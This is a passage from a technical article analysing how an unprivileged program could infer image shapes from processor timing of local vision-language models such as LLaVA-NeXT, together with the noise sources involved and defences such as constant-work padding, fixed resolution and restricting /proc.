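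With two seconds of noise (σ) on the AMD computer, an observer would confuse squares with 1:2 images only 0.3% of the time. Tall screenshots make the task harder because they give four crops, which leaves neighbouring groups only 5.5 seconds apart (Δ). Noise can then push a four-crop time over the cut-off on either side. If three, four and five crops were equally common, the error rate would be 4/3 × Φ(−Δ/2σ), or about 11%.

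These figures also need a baseline. If 90% of a user's images give five crops, an observer who always guesses five without measuring anything is wrong only 10% of the time.

Real noise is also lopsided, because an interruption can add many seconds to a run but nothing makes one much faster than normal. Large errors are therefore probably more common than in a bell curve.

### Long text can look like extra crops

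The language model processes text and visual tokens the same way during prompt evaluation, so a long question can take as long as a larger image. On the AMD computer, each additional crop of 576 visual tokens took about 5.5 seconds, or roughly 9.5 milliseconds per token. At that rate, 1,152 extra text tokens, about 850 English words, would take 11 seconds, as long as two crops.

The next table uses the straight line through the two AMD timings to estimate prompt evaluation times for LLaVA-NeXT.

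| Request | Visual tokens | Extra text tokens | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:2 image, short question | 1,728 | 0 | 18 s |
| 1:2 image, 430 extra words | 1,728 | 576 | 23.5 s |
| Tall screenshot, short question | 2,304 | 0 | 23.5 s |
| 1:2 image, 850 extra words | 1,728 | 1,152 | 29 s |
| Square image, short question | 2,880 | 0 | 29 s |

The match is approximate because text does not go through the vision encoder. If the encoder accounts for about 4% of the work, the 1:2 image would need about 1,200 extra text tokens, rather than 1,152, to match the square image.

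Prompts of this length are common. A user may paste in two pages of a contract and ask whether a scan matches them, and a chat application may resend the earlier conversation with each new message. If prompt length varied by about 500 tokens between requests, the variation would add nearly five seconds of noise on the AMD computer. By the formula above, the observer would confuse squares with 1:2 images about 12% of the time.

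Faster hardware speeds up text tokens and visual tokens together, so about 1,150 text tokens still take roughly as long as two crops, and an observer can still mistake one for the other. More precise timing doesn't help much. To tell them apart, the observer needs other evidence, such as the length of the user's typical questions or a sign of how long the vision encoder ran.

### Cached prompts, several images and long replies

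A program that keeps the model loaded can also keep the record of a prompt it has already processed. If the user then asks a second question about the same picture, the model only has to process the new words. Prompt evaluation for a 30-token follow-up question would take about 0.3 seconds on the AMD computer, even if the picture originally took 29 seconds. An observer might conclude that the second request had no image.

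If the program has discarded the record, it has to process the image again along with the conversation so far, so the same picture takes slightly longer with each question.

Reuse can itself leak information, because a request that finishes unusually quickly suggests that the model has seen the same prompt before. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025), a study of leaks from the matrix-multiplication unit in some Intel server processors, lists reuse among the model behaviours that timing could expose.

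When a request contains several images, the running time depends on their total number of crops. Five crops could come from one photo, or from a tall screenshot with four and a small thumbnail with one. Eight could come from two screenshots, or from a photo and a 1:2 image. An observer who assumes one image per request would overestimate that image's crop count, or measure a time that fits no single image.

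A long reply can also cancel out the 11-second gap on the AMD computer, unless the observer can tell when the reply begins. In a chat window that shows words as they arrive, the small bursts of work needed to redraw the text might reveal when it begins, but Hadad and Guri did not test this.

### Other programs and the scheduler

The operating system's scheduler decides which program runs on which core. If a model uses eight cores of a 16-core processor, the scheduler can usually put a browser and a music player on the other eight, and the model loses little time. Competition for cores becomes serious when the model uses all of them or when another demanding program starts.

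llama.cpp divides each large calculation among its threads and waits for all of them to finish before it continues. A single thread that has to share its core can therefore hold up the others. On the AMD computer, a 1:2 image would take as long as a square if the model ran at 62% of its normal speed throughout.

The type of core also affects the running time. The Intel processor in Hadad and Guri's main computer has eight fast cores and eight slower ones designed to save power. Pinning keeps the model on the same core for every run. Without it, the scheduler may use the fast cores for one image and a mixture of both types for the next.

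Many processors also let two threads share one core (simultaneous multithreading), and each thread then runs more slowly than it would alone. Hadad and Guri leave to future work the effects of core sharing, power management and, in machines with several processors, memory layout.

In their appendix, they defend pinning by arguing that a real attacker could watch which core the model uses and move its own program there. That would help measure cache activity, but it would not make the model's running time steadier. The operating system could still move the model, and the attacker's program would slow the model down if it were busy on the same core.

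Other programs also make it harder to find the start and end of a run. If a video call begins halfway through, the processor stays busy after the model has finished. Two images sent in quick succession can also look like one long run. The resulting timing errors can be as long as a whole run, and a more precise clock would not prevent them. Per-process figures for the model avoid most of these errors, but the system-wide figures in /proc/stat do not.

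### What the load test measured

Hadad and Guri did run one experiment with other work in the background. They used stress-ng, a program that creates artificial load, to keep two more cores busy and put pressure on the last-level cache. They then compared the average number of cache misses for random noise and for X-rays:

| Content | Idle computer | Two extra cores busy |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 16.9 billion | 17.1 billion |
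| X-ray | 17.9 billion | 18.1 billion |
| Difference | 1.0 billion | 1.0 billion |

Both counts rose by 0.2 billion, so the difference between them stayed the same. Hadad and Guri conclude that moderate load does not remove the cache signal. The constant difference is only limited evidence for this, because individual runs can spread out and overlap while the averages stay the same distance apart. The paper's table includes no measure of that spread and no error rate under load.

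The experiment does not test the timing leak, because the paper gives no running times for these runs and compares two kinds of image content rather than two shapes. The load was also mild for a 16-core processor, since the scheduler could keep it off the model's core.

An 11-second gap would probably still be detectable with this much interference, and a 62-second gap almost certainly would be. This is an inference from the size of the gaps, and no published measurement confirms it.

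### Clock speed, heat and thread count

Processors change their clock speed to save power and stay cool. At half its normal clock speed, a processor takes about twice as long to do the same arithmetic. A 1:2 image that normally takes 18 seconds would then take about 36, longer than a square image takes at full speed.

Unplugging a laptop's charger can cause this kind of slowdown. Heat can also slow the processor, but more gradually. If a user processes ten scans in a row, the last may take longer than the first even though all ten have the same shape. On Linux, an observer could correct for part of this, because ordinary programs can read each core's current clock speed.

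Kalyanapu and colleagues tested how much clock speed affects a different timing leak. They ran an Intel server processor at several fixed speeds and measured how long one matrix instruction took after the matrix unit had been idle. The delay changed with the clock speed, but the signal for their leak was still visible. Even at 800 megahertz, well below the processor's usual speed, a difference of 9,000 clock cycles remained.

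The number of threads has a similar effect. If using twice as many cores halved the running times on the AMD computer, a 1:2 image would take 9 seconds and a square one 14.5. The gap would shrink to 5.5 seconds, and an observer who expected the old times would misjudge both shapes. The total busy time of all cores in /proc/stat changes less with the thread count, so it would be more reliable than the running time.

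Loading the model mainly affects the first image of a session. Reading 4 gigabytes takes about eight seconds from a drive that delivers 500 megabytes per second, and less than two at 3 gigabytes per second. In Hadad and Guri's cold runs, the gap between shapes stayed the same because every run began from the same state. In ordinary use, the time for the first image of the day includes loading, while the time for later ones may not. If the computer runs short of memory, Linux may also drop parts of the model and read them again later, which adds a delay at an unpredictable moment.

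### Graphics processors

Many people run local models on a graphics processor (GPU), which makes prompt evaluation much faster. Hadad and Guri argue that using a GPU would not remove the leak, because the main processor still prepares the image and manages memory, and in some computers both processors share the same memory. They report no measurements of the model running on a GPU.

The gap would be smaller. Zhan and colleagues' formula for a small model on a laptop graphics card gives about 0.77 seconds for 1,152 input tokens. Ordinary variation in reply length could completely hide a gap of that size, and a faster card would shrink it further.

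/proc/stat also becomes less informative. The program that controls the GPU may check constantly for the result, which keeps a core busy, so the busy time still follows the model's work. If the program instead sleeps until the GPU finishes, the main processor's work on the image is mostly decoding and resizing, which depends more on the size of the original file than on the number of crops.

An observer could try to watch the GPU itself. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) shows one way to do this on NVIDIA cards without special permissions. When two programs use such a card, it normally runs them in turn, giving each a slice of time. The researchers found that a slice lasts at most about two milliseconds.

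The observing program repeatedly runs an empty loop that needs about 2.5 milliseconds, slightly longer than one time slice. The card therefore interrupts the loop, runs the other program for one slice and then finishes the loop. The observing program subtracts its own running time from the total to get the length of the other program's slice. Thousands of these measurements form a pattern, which a small neural network compares with patterns recorded in advance.

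Kim and colleagues tested the method on three cards released between 2018 and 2022:

- **Training:** It identified which of 20 image-recognition models another program was training, with an average F1 score of 94.40%. (F1 combines precision and recall into one figure.)
- **Web pages:** It identified which of 200 websites the Chrome browser was displaying, with an average accuracy of 92.84%.

Kim and colleagues then repeated the training test on one card with one, two or three other programs running on it. The average F1 score was 85.87% when the number of background programs was the same as during the advance recordings. When the number differed, the average fell to 67.67%, and in the worst case to 50.16%, which is still far better than guessing among 20 models. An observer therefore depends heavily on recordings made under similar conditions, although they point out that the observer could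 check the load with NVIDIA's monitoring tool and adapt.

They did not test image geometry or any vision-language model. Both of their targets also give the observer plenty of data. Training repeats the same operations many times, and each website recording contained 6,000 measurements, which take at least 15 seconds to collect. A vision-language model, by contrast, may process an image on a GPU in less than a second.

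Inferring an image's shape requires much less detail than identifying a website. The observer needs only the total time the model used the card, and measurements a few milliseconds apart could in principle show a gap of 0.77 seconds clearly. However, the observing program takes turns with the model and slows it down, so the method is no longer purely passive and changes the time it measures.

NVIDIA's monitoring tool, a less intrusive option, shows ordinary users how busy the card is and how many programs are using it. However, it averages utilization over a sixth of a second to a full second, depending on the card, which is too coarse to detect the smallest gaps.

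### Early-exit networks: repeated runs and equal times

Researchers have studied a similar timing leak for longer in early-exit networks. These are neural networks, often image classifiers, that can stop at several points. If the confidence score at an early exit is high enough, the network outputs its answer and skips the remaining layers. Its running time therefore depends on which exit it used, just as LLaVA-NeXT's depends on the number of crops.

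Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks*, tried to tell from the running time which exit a network had used, on a server with four GPUs. With one network on each GPU, they were right almost every time. With four networks on each GPU, average accuracy ranged from about 71% to 99.7%, depending on the network and the images. The exits differed by only a few milliseconds, so competition for the GPU was enough to make them harder to tell apart.

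Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing the Exit*, used a dedicated server with less timing noise. They identified the exit more than 99% of the time, even though some exits were only 0.26 milliseconds apart. The noise for that network was about 0.02 milliseconds. If that figure describes individual runs, the bell-curve formula predicts practically no errors, but they measured about 0.5%. Occasional long delays would explain the difference.

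The observer in their study is the cloud provider that runs the network, which knows exactly when each request starts and ends. An unprivileged program on a desktop computer has to infer both.

Li and colleagues also had an advantage that a passive observer lacks. They chose the inputs themselves, timed each one ten times and used the average. Averaging N runs divides random noise by √N, so the error formula becomes:

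error rate = Φ(−Δ√N/2σ)

With a gap of 0.1 seconds and 0.1 seconds of noise, ten runs reduce the error rate from 31% to about 6%, and 30 runs reduce it to 0.3%. Li and colleagues calculated how many runs would be enough to distinguish two exits with 95% confidence. Their condition works out as:

N ≥ 2 × (1.96σ/Δ)²

If the noise is twice the gap, this requires 31 runs of each input.

A passive observer of a local model cannot make it process an image again. The user may ask more questions about the same image, but if the program has cached the prompt, the model does not reprocess the image to answer them. The observer can learn more when a user works through a folder of similar files. Fifty scans of the same shape give the observer 50 measurements of one crop count, but the observer first has to know that the scans belong to the same group.

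Averaging removes only noise that differs from run to run. If all 50 requests include the same long instructions, or the laptop is on battery throughout, the average will be too high by the full delay this causes.

Total running time cannot reveal which of two paths a network took if both take equally long. Kalyanapu and colleagues tested a small early-exit classifier whose paths took essentially the same time, and they describe ordinary timing as ineffective against it. They still identified the path with 99.72% accuracy over 20,000 trials by using a different signal.

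That signal came from the processor's matrix unit, which switches off in stages when idle and takes time to switch back on. The observing program ran on the same core as the network and timed a matrix instruction of its own, which ran faster if the network had used the unit recently. The instruction took about 50 clock cycles when the unit was fully on and about 20,000 when it had been idle for longest.

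This signal also weakened as the difference in work shrank. In another test, a model sent each input to one of two subnetworks with different numbers of layers. The observer identified the right subnetwork every time when the two differed by at least eight layers, 90% of the time when they differed by five, and 69% when they differed by three. With a difference of two layers, the observer was right 46% of the time, no better than guessing.

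The confusion between text and crops is similar to the early-exit case. A 1:2 image with 850 extra words takes about as long as a square image with a short question, but the vision encoder processes three crops for the first and five for the second. A signal that showed how long the encoder ran could distinguish the two. Nobody has demonstrated such a signal for LLaVA-NeXT, and the method in *GATEBLEED* would not transfer directly, because ordinary desktop processors lack the matrix unit it relies on.

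### What a convincing test would report

Narrow testing is common in this field. Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and Geimer (2026), in *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect*, reviewed 83 papers on side channels in processor hardware, published at leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. They looked for 19 kinds of testing flaw and found an average of 5.72 per paper, counting partial flaws. Of the papers to which the question applied, 37% did not test how well the attack withstood noise, and another 25.9% tested this only partially. About 17% of all the papers tested their attacks only in highly controlled or simplified conditions.

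The review covers channels such as caches, not running times read from /proc/stat, but most of its advice applies equally well here. This table compares its main recommendations with Hadad and Guri's experiment and a possible test of the timing leak.

| What to report | Hadad and Guri | A test in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | No errors between two shapes, using times from the model's own log | Errors for each crop count, using times measured by a separate program |
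| Effect of noise | Average cache misses with two busy cores | Error rates from an idle machine up to a heavily loaded one |
| Number of samples | 250 images per category; size of the combined test not given | Number of images, and number of runs the observer needs for each guess |
| Machines and settings | Two desktop processors, with the model pinned | Laptops and GPUs as well, with the model unpinned and different power settings and thread counts |
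| Versions | Shortened llama.cpp identifier; size of the language model not given | Exact versions of the program, model and operating system |
| Code | Scripts and a sample of the images made public | The same, plus the recorded timings |

Fayolle and colleagues also recommend measuring the smallest difference an attack can detect, rather than relying on its success against a familiar target. For LLaVA-NeXT, the test should include tall screenshots, because squares and 1:2 images are the easiest pair of large images to tell apart. It should also vary the length of the question and the reply independently of the image. If the observer's guesses varied with the amount of text as much as with the number of crops, a high score on short, identical prompts would be weak evidence of how the attack would perform against a real user.

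## Defences: equal work, fixed resolution and restricted statistics

The timing leak occurs because the model does more work for some images than for others and other programs can see how long the work takes. A defence can even out the work or hide how long it takes. Hadad and Guri propose defences of both kinds but did not build or test any.

### Equal work: five crops for every image

The most direct defence, which Hadad and Guri call constant-work padding, is to make LLaVA-NeXT process five crops for every image. An observer who works out the crop count then learns nothing about the image's size or shape.

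They estimate the added running time from their existing timings. On the Intel computer, a 1:2 image would take 111 seconds instead of 49, an increase of 126%. On the AMD computer, it would take 29 seconds instead of 18, an increase of 61%.

Most images would cost less than this. Squares, ordinary photos and A4 pages already give five crops, so padding adds nothing to them, and the average cost depends on what the user works with. Suppose that 90% of images give five crops, 5% give four and 5% give three. By the AMD fit of 1.5 seconds plus 5.5 seconds per crop, the average time without padding is:

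0.9 × 29 + 0.05 × 23.5 + 0.05 × 18 ≈ 28.2 seconds

Padding increases the time by about 3%, to 29 seconds. On the Intel computer, the increase would be about 4% if a four-crop image takes 80 seconds there. The next table applies the AMD fit to other users.

| The user's images | Average without padding | With padding | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% five crops, 5% four, 5% three | 28.2 s | 29 s | 3% |
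| All tall phone screenshots | 23.5 s | 29 s | 23% |
| All large 1:2 images | 18 s | 29 s | 61% |
| All thumbnails of up to 336×336 pixels | 7 s | 29 s | About 310% |

Padding can also reduce detail. If the program fits every image onto the 672×672 canvas, a 1080×2340 screenshot shrinks to 310×672 pixels instead of 336×728, which leaves 15% fewer pixels. A receipt with a ratio of 3 to 1 ends up with 56% fewer.

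The program could instead keep the normal grid and add blank crops until there are five. That preserves the detail, but the language model has to process the blank crops too. If the program discarded them after the encoder, most of the time difference would remain, because the encoder does only about 4% of the arithmetic. LLaVA-NeXT's original implementation has this problem even with the forced canvas, because its unpadding step removes the tokens that cover only padding. A 1:2 image on the 672×672 canvas therefore ends up with 1,776 tokens, the same number as on the strip of two.

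Users of llama.cpp can get the same effect as the forced canvas without changing the program by adding blank borders to every image until it is a square more than 336 pixels wide. The grid rule then always gives five crops. The observer can still tell how many images a request contains, and the lengths of the question and reply still affect the running time.

No published study appears to have built and timed an equal-work defence for a vision-language model, but researchers have tested equal work on a much smaller scale. In *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*, Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026) rewrote five activation functions, the small calculations that a neural network applies to each number between layers. An ordinary version may run different code for positive and negative numbers, which can take different amounts of time.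 The new versions run the same sequence of instructions for every number and then select the right result. All five took exactly 108 clock cycles for every input tested.

Tyvodar and colleagues warn that a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, can undo this kind of protection while optimising the code, so the finished program has to be checked. The same is true of crop padding, because a later step such as unpadding can remove the extra work. The padding does not need to be as precise, since a few stray cycles are negligible next to a gap of 11 seconds.

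### Fixed resolution: one small square for every image

Hadad and Guri also propose equalising the work with a "Privacy Mode" that turns AnyRes off and shrinks every image to a single small square. LLaVA-1.5 already works like this and took nearly the same time for both shapes. By the AMD fit, Privacy Mode would also be fast, since one crop takes about 7 seconds, less than half the time of a 1:2 image today.

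Since the June 2025 change to llama.cpp, users can also make LLaVA-NeXT process only the overview by manually shrinking every image to fit within 336×336 pixels.

Fixing the resolution makes the model less accurate on small print. In 2024, LLaVA's researchers tested one small model, trained with AnyRes and crops of 384×384 pixels, at several settings. These included the normal setting, a single view, and two views of the whole image, one as a crop and one as the overview.

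| Test | Up to 2×2 crops and overview | Two whole views | One whole view |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 58.8 | 44.9 | 37.3 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 49.2 | 33.3 | 29.0 |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 25.7 | 20.9 | 19.9 |
| OK-VQA (photos and general knowledge) | 36.5 | 37.5 | 36.6 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 59.6 | 59.3 | 60.3 |

With a single view, the model lost about 40% of its score on charts and more than a third on documents, but almost nothing on the last two tests. A privacy mode would therefore suit someone who asks what is in a photograph much better than it would suit the clinics and law offices in Hadad and Guri's examples.

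Two whole views did better than one on documents, and the tests took about 16 minutes with either setting. The second view adds hardly any detail, so the improvement probably comes from matching the input format used in training. With either setting, the model does the same amount of work for every image, so a developer adding a privacy mode to an AnyRes model should probably try two views first.

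A model trained for a fixed size loses less accuracy. In *Feast Your Eyes*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) retrained LLaVA-1.5 with several ways of handling large images and compared them on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. They also designed a version with two encoders, one for a small copy of the image and one for a large copy. The program merges the second encoder's results into the first's, so the extra detail adds few or no tokens.

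| Design | Visual tokens | TextVQA score | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 336-pixel square | 576 | 59.4 | 23.8 |
| One 672-pixel square | 2,304 | 64.2 | 12.7 |
| AnyRes | About 2,880 | 65.1 | 14.8 |
| Two encoders, 768 pixels | 576 | 64.3 | 23.5 |
| Two encoders, 1,024 pixels | 1,024 | 67.1 | 19.7 |

AnyRes is the only design in the table whose workload depends on the image's shape. The two-encoder version at 1,024 pixels scored two points higher with about a third of the tokens, so a fixed workload does not require blurring the image. However, simply enlarging the square input has limits. At 1,022 pixels, LLaVA-1.5 needed 5,329 tokens per image, more than its language model could handle well, and its score fell to 37.8.

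A user cannot switch an existing copy of LLaVA-NeXT to the two-encoder design, because that design requires a separately trained model. Gemma 4 is a more practical choice because its workload is already nearly constant.

### A few cost levels

Equal work requires a lot of extra computation when images vary widely in size. With its default upper limit, Qwen2-VL would have to process 16,384 tokens for a thumbnail that normally needs 121. A compromise that requires less computation is to choose a few levels of work and round every image up to the next level.

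If there are k levels, and all images at the same level take the same time apart from random noise, an observer can learn at most which level an image belongs to. The running time therefore reveals at most log₂ k bits per image on average. This limit is 1 bit for two levels, 2 bits for four, and zero for a single level, which is the same as equal work. As with crop counts, the average reaches the limit only when all the levels are equally likely. Timing the same image again does not raise the limit, because the image stays at the same level, but a folder of 50 different images can reveal up to 50 times as much as one.

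For Qwen2-VL, a developer might use seven levels that double from 256 tokens to 16,384. The limit would be log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, compared with the 6.4 bits estimated earlier for an observer who can measure the token count to within 5%. Everyday images would fall into these levels:

| Image | Normal tokens | Level | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbnail, 300×300 | 121 | 256 | 112% |
| Video frame, 1080×1920 | 2,691 | 4,096 | 52% |
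| Phone screenshot, 1080×2340 | 3,276 | 4,096 | 25% |
| A4 page at 300 dots per inch | 11,125 | 16,384 | 47% |
| 3:4 phone photo, 3024×4032 | 15,552 | 16,384 | 5% |

An observer could no longer tell the A4 page from the photo, or the screenshot from the video frame. If each level is twice the one before, rounding up to the next level at most doubles the token count, except for images below the lowest level. The average increase is about 44% if image sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

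LLaVA-NeXT has four possible crop counts in current versions of llama.cpp, so the most it can leak is already 2 bits. Rounding one crop up to three, and four up to five, would halve that maximum. For the user whose images produce five crops 90% of the time, the average leak would fall from 0.57 bits to 0.29, and the average running time on the AMD computer would rise by about 1%, compared with 3% for full padding.

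The limit is an average, and a rare image can reveal much more. This user's 1:2 images would still be the only ones at the lower level, so detecting one would give the observer 4.3 bits. If the unusual images are the sensitive ones, they should share a level with common images, even if that takes more time.

### Delaying the answer

A program could also work at normal speed but delay its answer so that every reply appears to take equally long. Operators of shared servers can use this method because their customers see only the time a reply arrives.

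In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) built such a defence against a different leak. Many servers reuse cached prompts across customers, so a reply starts sooner if someone else's prompt began with the same words. An attacker can send guesses at that prompt and see which one gets a fast reply.

Mirage works as follows:

1. It counts how many different continuations each customer tries after the same sensitive opening. By default, it lets the first one through at full speed.
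2. If more follow in quick succession, it estimates from recent traffic how long a prompt of that length takes without reuse. It picks a time that about 97% of such prompts would not exceed.
3. It holds the first word of the reply until that time, then delays every later word by the same amount. Without this step, the words that had built up during the wait would arrive in a burst and give the delay away.

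The graphics processor does no extra work and can serve other customers during the wait. In tests with an eight-billion-parameter model, the typical wait for the first word was 150 milliseconds for an ordinary customer and 418 milliseconds during an attack. With a larger model, one attack found the hidden word in 92.4% of cases without the defence and 0.2% with it.

Delaying replies does not protect a local model, because the observer monitors the processor rather than the reply. Suppose that llama.cpp finished processing a 1:2 image after 18 seconds on the AMD computer but held the answer until 29 seconds had passed. A program reading /proc/stat would still detect that the cores went idle after 18 seconds. Yan and Zhang exclude such leaks from their threat model. Mirage also starts delaying replies only when it detects a suspicious series of guesses, and a passive observer sends nothing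 for it to detect.

To mislead the local observer, the program would have to keep the same number of cores busy for the remaining 11 seconds. It could not do this at low priority, since /proc/stat counts low-priority work separately. The user would wait as long as with equal work, and an observer with access to cache counters might still recognise the filler, because a simple loop causes few cache misses. The one advantage is that a fixed finishing time can also hide differences in the length of the question and reply, if it is late enough for the longest request.

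Delaying replies is useful on its own when the observer is on a different machine from the model. If a workstation runs the model for colleagues over a network, the delay can hide the running time from someone watching the encrypted traffic.

### Restricting the statistics

The operating system can also stop unprivileged programs from reading how busy the processor is. On Linux, an administrator can do this by mounting /proc with the subset=pid option, which hides /proc/stat and the other system-wide files there. According to *proc(5)*, the Linux manual page, the option has been available since Linux 5.8.

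System monitors read the same files to display processor and memory use, so they stop working properly for anyone under the restriction. Other software can fail too. In *Should services be able to run without /proc?*, a discussion among developers of systemd (the program that starts and manages services on most Linux systems), one participant points out that Linux provides many of its programming interfaces through /proc.

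An administrator can limit the damage by restricting only untrusted programs. systemd's ProcSubset setting can apply subset=pid to a single service. Linux Audit's *ProcSubset setting* warns that this may break all but trivial programs and generally recommends the ProtectProc setting instead. ProtectProc does not help here because it hides other users' processes, much as hidepid does, but leaves /proc/stat readable. ProcSubset also does not stop an observer hidden in an ordinary desktop application, because systemd does not normally confine such applications in this way.

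Linux developers have long known about the problem. Ubuntu's *CVE-2011-4917* (2022), an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, describes an information leak through /proc/stat in Linux versions up to 3.1. Ubuntu gave it low priority and did not fix it in its 14.04 release, because the kernel's developers considered the existing controls sufficient. A note in the entry suggests changing mount options and file permissions instead.

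Android's developers accepted the loss of monitoring apps when they closed the file. A change by the security developer Daniel Micay, *restrict access to timing information in /proc*, preserves some legitimate uses. It blocks access to several files that reveal timing, except for the debugging shell that app developers use and a few system services. A desktop distribution could make a similar exception for its own system monitor, though users who install a different one would need a way to approve it.

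Restricting /proc/stat alone would not be enough, because /proc/uptime gives the total time that all cores have spent idle, which is almost as useful to an observer. Schwarz (2023), a security researcher, confirmed in a mailing-list discussion that ordinary Linux programs can generally also read /proc/interrupts. Idle cores usually receive fewer timer signals than busy ones, so those counts may show when the model is running. The subset=pid option hides all three files, but the observer can still time a small task of its own and notice when it slows down. How well that would work depends on how much the two programs compete for cores and memory.

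Hadad and Guri also recommend stricter limits on hardware performance counters, which Debian and Ubuntu already impose by default. The limits block the cache measurements, but they also require developers to ask for permission to profile their software. Hadad and Guri acknowledge that the limits do not affect coarse timing.

### Adding noise

Adding a random delay to each run is a weaker defence than doing a fixed amount of work. Noise only increases the number of measurements an attacker needs, even if it is much larger than the signal. The developer known as Solar Designer (2011) made this standard objection in a discussion about /proc/[pid]/io, a file that shows how much data a process reads and writes. Making the values constant or removing them is better, and Solar Designer was willing to break the disk monitor iotop for ordinary users to do so.

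The objection is slightly weaker for a local vision-language model, because a passive observer usually gets only one measurement of each image. Even so, random delays compare badly with padding. Suppose that the program adds a busy delay of anywhere between 0 and M seconds, with every value equally likely, and that 1:2 and square images are equally common. If the gap between them is Δ seconds and M is larger than Δ, the best possible observer has an error rate of:

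error rate = ½ × (1 − Δ/M)

With the 11-second gap on the AMD computer, raising the observer's error rate to 40% requires delays of up to 55 seconds, or 27.5 seconds on average. Padding adds 11 seconds to the 1:2 images and nothing to the squares, and it raises the error rate to 50%, the same as guessing.

Random delays also fail when a user works through a folder of similar files. Any run shorter than 29 seconds must come from a 1:2 image, and each 1:2 image has a one-in-five chance of producing one. After ten 1:2 images, there is an 89% chance that at least one run has revealed the shape. Tyvodar and colleagues found a similar weakness in a much smaller setting, where they added random delays to activation functions but could still tell the functions apart by comparing the timings with patterns recorded in advance.

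Defenders who rely on noise can at least measure how much they need. *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (Li, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this. The defender chooses a maximum success rate for the attacker and a confidence level, and the method uses repeated trials to determine how much noise is enough.

Adding noise to the published statistics would not slow the model down. Xiao, Reiter and Zhang (2015), in *Mitigating storage side channels using statistical privacy mechanisms*, changed Linux to add carefully chosen noise to the values in /proc. They then adjusted the noisy values to follow the rules that other programs rely on. They report that the method can counter known leaks while keeping /proc useful for monitoring.

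That balance is probably much harder to achieve for image timing. A system monitor can leave out the tiny change caused by a keystroke, but its purpose is to show activity such as a model keeping eight cores busy for half a minute. On the AMD computer, eight busy cores would add about 8,800 more units to /proc/stat for a square image than for a 1:2 image. If each reading included noise with a standard deviation of 8,800 units, an observer could still guess which shape was used 64% of the time by comparing one reading from before the run with one from after it. But all 16 cores together can add only 1,600 units in a second, so a monitor that updates every second would show almost nothing but noise.

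*The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026), which studies a different leak, also found noise less effective than a structural change. It considers an attacker who obtains Gemma 4's visual tokens and tries to read the image's text from them. When the researchers added moderate noise to the tokens, an attacker who retrained on noisy tokens still recovered 18 of 24 texts exactly. When they made the token grid coarser, the attacker recovered none.

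To mask the cache leak, Hadad and Guri suggest having the operating system run bursts of memory activity on idle cores while the model runs. This would slow other programs and drain laptop batteries. Steady activity would probably not be enough, since keeping two cores busy in their load test left the difference in cache misses unchanged. The bursts would have to vary unpredictably from run to run, and an observer could still average out some of that variation over a folder of similar images.
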